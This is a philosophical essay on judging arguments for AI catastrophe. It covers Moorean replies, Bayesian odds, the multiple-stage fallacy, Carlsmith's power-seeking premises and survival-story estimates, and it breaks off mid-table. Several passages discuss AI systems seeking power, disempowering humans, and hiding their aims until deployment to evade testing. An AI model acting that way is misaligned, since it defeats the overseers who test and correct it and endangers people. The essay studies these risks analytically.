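Independent support can be very weak. In the 2010 piece Craig set a minimum strength, following the philosophers George Mavrodes and Stephen Davis: each premise should be more plausible than its negation, which means its probability must be above 0.5.

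Unlike Ricón's rule, Craig's standard doesn't depend on how plausible the conclusion is. A premise with a probability of 0.6 meets Craig's standard, but it breaks Ricón's rule if the listener already gives the conclusion a probability of 0.8.

Craig was answering a reader who had sent in this argument:

1. It is raining.
2. The neighbour's dog is outside.
3. So it is raining and the neighbour's dog is outside.

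The reader worried that each premise might be plausible while the conclusion was not, because a good owner brings the dog in when it rains. For example, suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and the dog is always outside in dry weather but only a third of the time when it rains. The probability that the dog is outside is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Both premises are more likely true than false, but the conclusion, that the dog is out in the rain, has a probability of only 0.2. This is the lowest probability it can have when both premises are at 0.6, because their chances of being false, 0.4 each, add up to 0.8.

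Craig replied that we should consider all the evidence about the dog, including the rain, and that the second premise might then turn out to be less plausible than its negation. But the figure of 0.6 already accounts for the rain and how likely it is. The second premise becomes improbable only if we suppose that the first is true, in which case its probability falls to one third. Judging each premise separately misses this dependence, but asking how probable each premise is if the earlier ones are true gives the right answer here, 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

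In *Deductive Arguments and Probability*, Craig (2016) gave up the standard as "inadequate". The change followed a paper by the philosophers Timothy McGrew and John DePoe, and correspondence in which McGrew raised the lottery paradox. Craig now requires the premises, taken jointly, to be more probable than not, which guarantees that the conclusion is too.

Craig overstated this guarantee in *Probability and Faith*, a later reply to another reader, when he wrote that two premises at 60% leave the conclusion with a probability "no lower than 36%". That is correct if the premises are independent, but in general the minimum is 20%, as in the dog example.

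Even the corrected standard sets an odd threshold. Answering a question on the site AskPhilosophers, the philosopher Andrew Pessin (2012) thought it arbitrary to define a good argument by whether its premises are more plausible than their negations, and advised making them as plausible as possible. Sanford treats raising one's reasonable confidence in the conclusion as a main purpose of argument, and an argument can raise it a great deal even when its premises, taken together, are less likely than not. Suppose a listener gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and then meets a valid argument for it whose premises, taken together, she puts at 0.05. The argument falls far short of Craig's corrected standard, but unless she finds a reason to trust the premises less, she has to raise her credence in catastrophe fiftyfold.

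Several such arguments can also together support a conclusion more strongly than any one of them does alone. *Natural Theology and the Uses of Argument* (McGrew and Depoe 2013) defends using "weak" arguments as part of a cumulative case. If three valid arguments for the same conclusion each have a 0.3 chance that all their premises are true, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one argument is sound is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The probability is lower if the arguments share a doubtful premise.

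### What depends on the audience

The example of a forgetful listener helps distinguish a listener's opinions from her evidence. Ann believes that Smith is in neither the dining hall nor the library. Bob tells her that Smith is in one or the other and isn't in the library, so he must be in the dining hall. Ann would accept Bob's first premise only if she already accepted his conclusion, so Bob begs the question on Sanford's definition. But Smith told Ann yesterday that he would spend all of today going between the two rooms. She has forgotten this, and her reason for thinking that he isn't in the dining hall is bad.

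Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who devised the case, thinks Bob's argument can give Ann a good reason to accept its conclusion. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) replies that Ann may have a reason, but she isn't justified in believing the conclusion until she uses that reason. If having evidence without using it were enough, any fallacy would become a reasonable argument whenever the listener happened to have good evidence for its conclusion. The reply is convincing about what Bob's words achieve, and he would do better to remind Ann of what Smith said.

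The reminder would change which premises Ann accepts, and so whether Bob can persuade her. It would not change how strongly Smith's remark supports the first premise, or make that support depend on Smith being in the dining hall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement on a similar distinction. An argument's ability to resolve doubt depends on the audience, while its ability to transmit justification depends on how the evidence bears on its premises and conclusion.

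People also have different evidence, so two listeners can reasonably disagree about a premise. The newcomer who hasn't read Drexler has little reason to believe in self-copying machines, so an argument that starts from them gives her little reason to believe its conclusion. A chemist who has studied the designs may have much better grounds for accepting the premise, or for rejecting it. But how strongly the designs support the premise doesn't depend on who is listening, and the newcomer's incredulity doesn't show how strong that support is.

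## When an incredible conclusion counts against the premises

A listener's disbelief in a conclusion can be a good reason to reject an argument, even if she cannot say where the argument goes wrong. A well-known trick "proves" that 2 equals 1:

1. Let a = b, where neither is zero.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
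5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means that 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

A student who checks every line and finds no mistake should still conclude that there is one. She has far better reason to believe that 2 is not 1 than to trust her eye for errors in algebra. (The mistake is in line 5, because a − b is zero.)

Her response resembles a *Moorean reply*, which rejects an argument because the denial of its conclusion is more credible than one of its premises. Moore used this reply against sceptics, who argue that we know nothing about the world around us. Answering Bertrand Russell, he said he was surer that he knew an object was a pencil than he was of any assumption in the sceptical argument.

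### Which belief to give up

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that the premises of an argument are all true and a credence of 0.001 in its conclusion, then notices that the premises entail the conclusion. The laws of probability require her to change at least one of these credences but don't determine which, so a Moorean needs a reason why she should lower her credence in the premises. The philosopher Thomas Kelly considers several norms that might provide one in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?* (2005).

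Under KNOWN BETTER, a person weighing a sceptic's argument against her belief that she has hands should keep whichever claim she knows better. The idea comes from David Lewis, who described a Moorean fact as something we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it. But only true claims can be known. If she knows that she has hands, then some premise of the sceptic's argument is false, so she doesn't know that premise. If the sceptic is right, she doesn't know that she has hands. She therefore can't apply the norm until she has decided who is right.

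Under MORE PLAUSIBLE, we should keep the more plausible of two conflicting claims. Susanna Rinard's *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* shows why first impressions of plausibility are a poor guide. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers, and less obvious that two collections have the same size whenever we can pair off their members one to one. Yet we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on without leaving any number out, so the two claims conflict. On reflection, we should keep the pairing principle and give up the claim that seemed obvious.

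If "plausible" means plausible after careful reflection, the norm favours any sceptic who, after such reflection, still finds the premises more plausible than common sense. If "more plausible" means "more worthy of belief", the norm is correct but doesn't help us identify which claim is more worthy of belief. Rinard notes that Kelly also thinks the appeal to plausibility fails.

MORE CERTAIN is close to Moore's own wording and has a similar ambiguity. If certainty is a feeling, the norm rewards stubbornness. If certainty is how well the evidence supports a claim, we again have to work out which claim has more support.

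Under MORE CONFIDENT, a person faced with conflicting beliefs keeps the one she is more confident in. Kelly's main objection is that her confidence in a belief often depends on the assumption that there is no strong argument against it. For example, a curator might be 98% confident that a painting is genuine, partly because nobody has ever made a good case that it isn't. A chemist then finds a pigment in it that nobody manufactured until thirty years after the painter's death, and the curator is 90% confident in this result. Under the norm, the curator would reject the result and keep believing that the painting is genuine, because 98% is higher than 90%. But the 98% was reasonable only while no such result was known, so the curator can't use it to dismiss the result.

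The objection doesn't affect the algebra student, because her confidence that 2 is not 1 never depended on the absence of clever proofs to the contrary. She can infer that the proof has a hidden flaw. Kelly allows a similar inference against the sceptic, that because the conclusion is false, the argument contains a mistake nobody has found yet. How far someone can rely on this inference depends on whether their confidence would survive learning that there is a good argument for the other side.

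### Cases against principles

Kelly accepts the version of the Moorean reply that compares judgments about particular cases with general principles. Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief. But if you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, you may have a justified true belief about the time without knowing what time it is. A single case like this refutes the principle, so judgments about cases must carry considerable weight.

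The sceptic also relies on a general principle, for example that experience can't favour one hypothesis over another that predicts exactly the same experience. Accepting the sceptic's argument means giving up a huge number of judgments about cases, such as "I know I have hands" and "I know there is a table in front of me". According to Rinard, Kelly concludes that only someone who gave such judgments almost no weight would side with the sceptic, and that such a person could never reject a principle because of a counterexample.

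Rinard objects that judgments about cases can vary in weight. A gambler always thinks tails is more likely after a run of heads. In a class on probability, he learns that earlier tosses of a fair coin don't affect the next one. This one principle conflicts with hundreds of his judgments, but he should keep it, because those judgments all come from the same confusion and so their number adds little to their weight.

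Her other counterexample is a man who has never heard of scepticism. He is certain that the sun will rise tomorrow and thinks his certainty is justified. A philosopher describes a world in which the sun one day fails to rise, and the man realises he can't definitively rule it out. Most epistemologists would say he should give up his certainty about this and much else, although he may go on believing that the sun will rise.

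### How relativity overturned common sense

Many philosophers who use the Moorean reply against scepticism accept that science can correct common sense. Rinard quotes William Lycan, who holds that science can do this but metaphysics and philosophical intuition "can only throw spitballs". The usual explanation is that scientists can appeal to observations. Rinard uses special relativity to argue that observations aren't enough.

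Suppose Joe's piano recital and Sarah's baseball game happened at the same time. We would ordinarily think this is true no matter who measures it. According to special relativity, it can be true in one reference frame (roughly, as measured by someone moving in one way) and false in another, and no frame is more correct than any other.

A rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, makes exactly the same predictions as special relativity but holds that only one frame gives the true facts about simultaneity. No experiment could decide between them. Most physicists and philosophers prefer special relativity because it is simpler, with no extra fact about which frame is right. Their argument therefore also needs the premise that simpler theories deserve more credence.

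That premise is philosophical. A determined Moorean could keep absolute simultaneity, give up the preference for simplicity and accept the neo-Lorentzian view. Most people who understand the issue don't do this, so they must think a philosophical claim can be more worthy of belief than a common-sense one. Rinard concludes that a purely philosophical argument could also overturn common sense, if each of its premises were strong enough. She thinks the discoveries that the Earth is round and orbits the Sun rely on philosophical premises in much the same way, because any theory that contradicts common sense has a rival that fits the same data without doing so.

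One objection is that science has earned our trust in its assumptions by producing laptops and bridges, while philosophy has no such record. Rinard imagines the first scientist, who has all the evidence for special relativity but no record of past successes. She thinks this scientist could still reasonably prefer the simpler theory. So a premise can be strong without a track record. But a good record can still strengthen a premise, and arguments about unprecedented technology have little record to draw on.

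Another objection is that beliefs about simultaneity were never as secure as the belief that one has hands. Rinard answers with a story in which doctors need human hands to make a cure for cancer. You agree to donate yours, and surgeons promise to replace them with artificial ones that look and feel the same. When you wake up, your hands seem unchanged, yet you should believe they are fake. A conspiracy in which the doctors never operated would explain your experiences equally well, so your belief relies on a philosophical assumption about which explanation the evidence supports.

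Rinard's reasoning is weaker for arguments with several premises, because she compares each premise with the common-sense claim separately. Suppose you give a common-sense claim a credence of 0.85 and a philosophical premise 0.9, and at first treat the two as independent. You then discover that they can't both be true. Ruling out that combination and rescaling the remaining probabilities leaves the common-sense claim at 0.36. If it takes three independent premises at 0.9 to contradict the claim, the same calculation leaves it at 0.61, so the claim is still more likely than not to be true, even though each premise was initially more credible.

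### Extraordinary claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods will kill everyone. Reason's review of the book, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, calls this "an extraordinary claim" that needs extraordinary evidence, and says the book offers a "daisy chain of thought experiments" instead. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and Bayes' rule gives it an exact meaning.

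The *odds* on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of one in a thousand gives odds of 1 to 999. The *likelihood ratio* of some evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 999 on AI catastrophe, then studies a valid argument for it and finds no fault. She thinks she was sure to meet an argument she couldn't fault if catastrophe is coming, and that there was a 1 in 20 chance she would miss the flaw in a faulty argument if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 20, so her new odds are 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. She should be about 98% confident that the argument has a flaw she missed. This is the same inference to a hidden flaw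 as before, but it now allows for some chance that the conclusion is true.

Her conclusion depends heavily on where she started:

| Probability before | After a likelihood ratio of 20 | After a likelihood ratio of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.04% |

She needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to move from one in a thousand to even odds. Several independent checks can together provide that much evidence. If two more readers with the same record independently found no fault, the combined ratio would be 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, and her probability would be 89%. But if all three readers share a blind spot, the second and third add little.

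*Reason* is right that a chain of thought experiments is not an observation, but an argument can legitimately change someone's mind without new observations. For example, a man who knows the population of London can learn by argument that two Londoners must have the same number of hairs. If a thought experiment draws out a consequence of what the reader already accepts, asking for extraordinary evidence doesn't answer it. The reader has to say which accepted claim was wrong or which step doesn't follow.

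The review in *Reason* also tries to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. According to the review, this builds the conclusion into the premise, because an intelligent system then has to be an agent that shapes the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares could drop the definition and say only that companies will build machines that both predict and steer. Someone can accept that premise without believing in catastrophe, so it doesn't beg the question. The review itself says that companies are building such systems, and that the parts that set goals and plan are conventional, interpretable software. But developers now also train language models directly to plan and carry out long tasks.

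In a 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen made a related demand. He called the fear that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific" and asked what testable hypothesis lay behind it and what would falsify it. This is a good point, because if a claim makes the same predictions as its denial, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and no evidence can support the claim. The claim that AI will kill everyone does make a different prediction from its denial, but the decisive observation would come too late to be useful.

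The premises of an argument for extreme AI risk can be tested earlier than its conclusion. Andreessen disputes one of them, arguing that AI has no goals because it is not alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still finds moves that lead to checkmate. In Nintil, Ricón assumes that the dangerous system has no consciousness and that somebody has given it a harmful goal. Before an AI system is powerful enough to be dangerous, researchers can investigate whether it pursues a goal in that sense.

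### What makes a claim extraordinary

A claim with a low prior probability can still be easy to establish. Suppose a lottery draws one number from ten million, and a newspaper that prints the right number 99% of the time reports that 4,827,391 has won. The prior odds that this number won were 1 to 9,999,999. But if another number had won, the paper would have had to make a mistake and also happen to print this number out of the millions of wrong ones it could have printed. The report is therefore almost a billion times as likely if 4,827,391 won as if it didn't, so the odds that it is right are 99 to 1.

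People have argued many times that the world was about to end, and it hasn't. Andreessen compares concern about AI to millenarian movements, which expect society to be transformed suddenly and only the faithful to be rewarded. By Bayes' rule, if people keep producing persuasive arguments for doom whether or not doom is coming, one more such argument is weak evidence for it. A reader should lower the likelihood ratio of 20 if she thinks the earlier arguments would have persuaded her too.

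The comparison is much less useful once a reader has examined the premises. Whether a computer program can out-plan a person doesn't depend on who is worried about it, or on whether they are paid to worry, as Andreessen says some are. Those facts affect how far she should trust an expert's word, but they don't show that a premise she can check for herself is false.

Her prior also depends on which other events she compares AI with. Andreessen points to electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, all of which set off panics. That comparison gives a very low prior probability of catastrophe. Someone else might start with a much higher prior because humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Neither comparison fits well, since earlier inventions did not make plans and AI does not compete with us the way animal species compete with each other.

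### Whether "the world will go on as usual" is a Moorean fact

People who dismiss arguments for AI catastrophe may feel that they know the world will go on, much as Moore knew that he had hands. But Moore could see and feel his hands, whereas the belief that humanity will survive the next century is a prediction from past experience. That belief is open to Kelly's objection about confidence. People are so sure of it partly because nobody seems to have a good argument against it, so someone who meets what looks like a good argument can't dismiss it by appealing to that same confidence.

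The past also provides little evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. The claim is conditional, so a thousand ordinary years without such a system are consistent with both the claim and its denial. Kelly's preferred version of the reply doesn't help much either, because it sets many firm judgments about cases against a general principle, and nobody has experience of any cases involving superintelligence.

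The prediction that the world will go on limits what a consistent person can believe about the conditional claim. Suppose a man gives a credence of 0.001 to AI catastrophe this century and 0.1 to someone building a superintelligence by then. His credence that catastrophe will follow if someone builds one can be at most 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.01. He may have good reasons for being that confident in humanity's chances, but he now has to defend a specific claim about superintelligence that common sense doesn't settle. He could also decide that 0.1 was too high. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against lowering it, on the grounds that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence and its arrival is only a matter of time.

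The Moorean reply also depends on how strong the conclusion is. "Everyone will die" contradicts the belief that the world will go on, but "there is a 5% chance that everyone will die" doesn't, just as someone can believe that the sun will rise without being certain of it. Rejecting the second conclusion requires confidence that the risk is much lower than 5%, and nobody can see that the way Moore could see his hands. So the reply works better against near-certain doom than against Ricón's modest conclusion that AI risk is worth taking seriously.

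### Low priors and unconvincing evidence

A dispute on the forum LessWrong in 2026 concerned what a doubter should say after reading a book like Yudkowsky and Soares's. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed it, criticised its authors as overconfident, and put the probability of extinction from misaligned AI (AI with the wrong goals) at 2.6%. Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms wrote that it is "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it is inconclusive, since that is a problem with "your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves".

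A commenter objected that if there isn't enough evidence for an idea, the problem does seem to be with the idea. Harms answered with an example. Suppose that before the telescope was invented, somebody used a convoluted philosophical argument to claim that the planets are other worlds and that some have moons. A listener who gave the claim a 1% probability before hearing the argument will still give it about 1% afterwards. Harms thinks the accurate explanation for her disbelief is "my prior is low". The commenter replied that a person who believed the right theory without evidence, out of many equally plausible wrong ones, would simply be lucky. Harms then replaced the planets with an unspecified "wild idea X", saying that the point didn't depend on whether the idea was true.

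"The evidence isn't convincing" explains why the listener's credence hasn't moved, and "my prior is low" explains why it is 1% and not some other number. A second listener who starts at 50% and finds the same argument worthless should stay at 50%. Both can truthfully call the evidence unconvincing, but only the first has grounds for dismissing the claim, and those grounds are whatever justified her prior. The maxim about extraordinary claims also involves both a prior and a judgment of the evidence. Most of *Reason*'s review is about the evidence, and little of it explains why the claim should start with such a low probability.

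The neo-Lorentzian view predicts the same observations as special relativity, so every experiment has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two theories, and the choice between them depends entirely on their prior probabilities. Physicists who reject the neo-Lorentzian view think it deserved a lower prior, and they can explain why.

Failing to find good evidence for a claim can be evidence against it. The commenter argued that if the leading advocates write a whole book without making a convincing case, that is a reason to doubt them. The strength of that reason depends on how likely they were to write a convincing book if they were right. Suppose the chance of a convincing book is 40% if the danger is real and 10% if it isn't. The chance of an unconvincing book is then 60% if the danger is real and 90% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of two thirds. A reader who began by giving the danger a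 1% probability should lower it to about 0.7%.

Harms accepts the general principle, and would count the lack of consensus against the claim that AI doom is *obvious*. But Harms thinks that AI could be deadly without easy evidence beforehand, just as the planets could have moons before anyone had a telescope. If a convincing book is nearly as likely to be written whether or not the danger is real, an unconvincing one should hardly change the reader's mind. Believers who argue this way must also accept that a convincing book would not be strong evidence either.

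Some readers had a narrower complaint, that the book's title says everyone *will* die while its arguments show at most that everyone *might*. Harms replied that the book is a short introduction for the public, and that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. The authors' pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions without finding any. A reader without that experience can treat their confidence as testimony, but other people who have studied the problem for a long time are much less pessimistic, and their testimony counts too.

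### The cost of finding out

A low prior can also make it unreasonable to look at the evidence. Ricón makes this point by comparison with homeopathy, which most of us reject without having read its journals. The laws of probability partly support him. Before reading a book, a consistent person can't expect it to change her mind in a particular direction, because if she expected that, she should have changed her mind already. Her current credence must equal the average of the credences she might have after reading it, weighted by their probabilities.

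If she now gives AI catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that the book will bring her to 50% or more is at most 1 in 500. If it were higher, the average of her possible estimates after reading would be more than 1 in 1,000, even if every other estimate were zero. Someone who reads only to find out whether to believe in doom can reasonably decide that several hundred pages on nanotechnology aren't worth the time.

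The same calculation allows up to a 1 in 20 chance that she will end up at 2% or more, and even 2% might matter to her. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a 2.6% risk of extinction calls for much more effort to prevent it, and notes that a risk that high makes death from misaligned AI much more likely than death in a car accident. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* criticizes philosophers who dismiss AI risk for often leaving it unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. The decision not to read the book is justified only if one of these views is right.

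High stakes can't oblige anyone to read everything, since authors can claim high stakes for any theory. But a doubter can dismiss homeopathy with less effort than AI catastrophe, because researchers have run many controlled trials of homeopathic remedies and she can rely on somebody else's review of the results. Nobody can run a trial of superintelligence, and summaries of the arguments come mostly from people who already have a view. A short argument from premises the doubter already accepts, of the kind Ricón recommends, would let her find out with less effort whether a longer one is worth her time.

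Because engaging with the argument takes effort, she can also learn less from other people's reactions to it. Nintil quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who said in 2019 that there was very little detailed written criticism of the case for AI catastrophe, and that many AI researchers, perhaps most, who met a short version of it didn't find it very plausible. If Ricón is right, the lack of detailed criticism is weak evidence that the case is hard to answer, because the people best placed to criticise it would have stopped reading early, whether or not it was any good. For the same reason, the researchers' first reactions are limited evidence against the case. Garfinkel thought that we should take those reactions seriously, but a researcher who rejected a summary because it mentioned nanotechnology may never have considered the rest of the argument.

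## Arguments for AI catastrophe with many premises

Few people can judge directly how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. It is easier to split the claim into steps and judge each step on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that every step happens:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

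If the steps together guarantee a catastrophe, its probability is at least as high as this product. Believers and doubters can also use the list to find which steps they disagree about.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a well-known example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives. And they understand, when planning, what they could do with power over people. The argument is that by 2070 all of the following will be true:

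| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
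| 5. This ends with nearly all humans permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. None of the premises mentions nanotechnology or recursive self-improvement.

The two premises at 40% lower the total the most. Premise 3 could be false because developers will be looking for dangerous behaviour and may find most of it in testing. A system might hide its aims until deployment, but only if it cares about being deployed and nobody catches it. Premise 5 could be false because a system that causes $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be very far from controlling the world, and people might contain the problem at that point.

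Carlsmith warns against taking the numbers too seriously. Carlsmith's central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on mood, and using low or high figures for every premise gives a range from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small changes to the original figures are enough to reach around 10%. Raising both 40% figures to 60% gives 11.6%, while treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9%.

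### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him about a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

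Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this forecast to illustrate three errors.

The first is failing to take the earlier stages into account. If Trump has won four stages, he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver thought, and his chances in the fifth are better than they looked in August. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise affects us less than experiencing one. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death can later be revived. One reader pointed out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they do go well, one likely reason is that cryonics has become popular, which would also make somebody more likely to develop a way to revive people.

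The second error is overlooking other routes to the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, notes that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a convention fight, never happened.

The third is reluctance to give high probabilities. Suppose a step has a probability of 0.8, and we split it into two equally probable parts. Each part should get about 0.89. Someone who thinks 0.8 sounds confident enough and gives it to both parts ends up at 0.64, although nothing about the world has changed. The more steps there are, the more this matters:

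| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

If each of an argument's six steps has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is about 26%, compared with about 74% if each step has a 95% chance. Most of us would call every step probable in both cases, and it is hard to tell whether a claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet is 80% or 95% likely.

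A sceptic can take advantage of this by adding steps. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, an old forum post, lists five premises for runaway self-improvement and calls the case "strongly conjunctive". The first three are that such self-improvement is logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so the three together are as probable as the third alone. The post gives no numbers, but a reader who gave the three premises 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and multiplied them would get 0.28 instead of the correct 0.5.

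Yudkowsky recommended never reasoning in stages, and Arbital quotes his verdict that it is "a doomed methodology". That goes too far, because one famous failed forecast tells us little about how well such forecasts do in general. A reply to Yudkowsky also quotes a forecaster from the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Another reader complained that the word "fallacy" blurs the difference between splitting a claim into stages and doing so badly. Kaufman's response, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), fairly describes all three errors as ways to "screw up predictive modeling". People also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.

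### A version with fewer premises

Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's criticism in the report and agrees that there are other routes to catastrophe. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2, or a system might seek power even though it lacks one of the three APS properties. The 5% is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

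To guard against the other two errors, Carlsmith makes every credence conditional on the earlier premises and restates the argument with only three:

1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. It is much harder to build safe ones than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. The dangerous ones disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%).

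The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. Carlsmith also states both versions in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and the probability is again about 95%. The agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is free of bias, because Carlsmith chose the new numbers after getting used to the old ones and tried to keep them consistent. Carlsmith admits that the exercise probably doesn't do much to remove such biases.

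Short arguments can mislead too, because they can hide how many things have to happen. The third premise of the short version covers the last three of the long one. Suppose a reader gives it 50%. To be consistent, she has to give premises 4, 5 and 6 of the long version about 79% each on average. If those figures seem too high to her, she may have accepted the 50% too quickly, or she may be too reluctant to give high numbers. Once she splits the premise, she can see that her credences conflict and has to look at the reasons for each step to find out which to change. As Carlsmith says, the possibility of bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

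### Splitting survival

We can also list the ways in which humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. ("Destroy" here includes leaving people unable to make meaningful choices about their lives, and the period is a few thousand years.) If humanity survives, one of the premises is false, and they describe four main ways for that to happen:

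- **Technical plateau.** The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Each story has its own difficulty. Progress has been fast, and a great deal of money and talent is going into continuing it. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each want the benefits. The goals of powerful systems may conflict with ours because both sides need resources and because people plan to control AI. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful, but its reliability has limits.

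Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of safety, so catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. The risk is again a product of probabilities, in this case each layer's chance of failing when the earlier ones have failed. If each of these chances is 50%, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

Cappelen and colleagues think this framing shifts the burden of proof. Stories about survival are speculative, as stories about doom are, and a doubter has to say which survival story she expects to come true. The framing can't change what a consistent person should believe, because the probabilities of doom and survival add up to 1, but it can help her notice what she is assuming. To bring the risk down to 0.1%, she would have to give every layer about an 82% chance of working even after the others had failed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk requires unreasonable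 confidence, and at 0.1% they have a good case. Their case is weaker at 1%, which requires only about 68% per layer, or less if she has strong reasons to expect one particular story.

These figures have to be conditional probabilities, as in Carlsmith's argument. Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity to a castaway who could be rescued by either of two shipping companies. The figure for the second company has to be the probability that it sends a boat if the first one doesn't.

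A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, each of three safeguards works 90% of the time, and if it is hard, 30% of the time. Before we know which is true, each safeguard has a 40% chance of failing, and multiplying the three chances gives a 6.4% risk that all of them fail. But the first failure would suggest that AI is hard to control, so the second safeguard would then have a 62.5% chance of failing and, if it did, the third would have a 69% chance. The true risk is about 17%, nearly three times as high.

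The philosopher Leonard Dung replied that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, and the aligned ones might restrain the others. Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimated risk too high, so this method gives an upper bound. Methods that list routes to catastrophe may give a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues accepted the point and were happy to add a fifth story. If it also had a 50% chance of working after the others failed, the estimate would fall from 6% to 3%. An optimist can lower the estimate by adding survival stories, much as a sceptic can by adding stages.

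Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they have left out much. They compare their estimate to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but the friend is unlikely to stay away for a reason nobody thought of. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because we know from long experience why people miss parties, but nobody has experience of surviving superhuman AI.

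Dung suggests combining the two kinds of estimate. This would give a range for the risk only if both estimates concerned the same catastrophe over the same period and the figures for the listed steps were accurate. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, so it can't serve as the lower end of a range for all AI catastrophes over thousands of years.

### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

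Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of a 2.6% risk from misaligned AI also comes from a list of ways to survive:

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance it does, if the earlier ones fail | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
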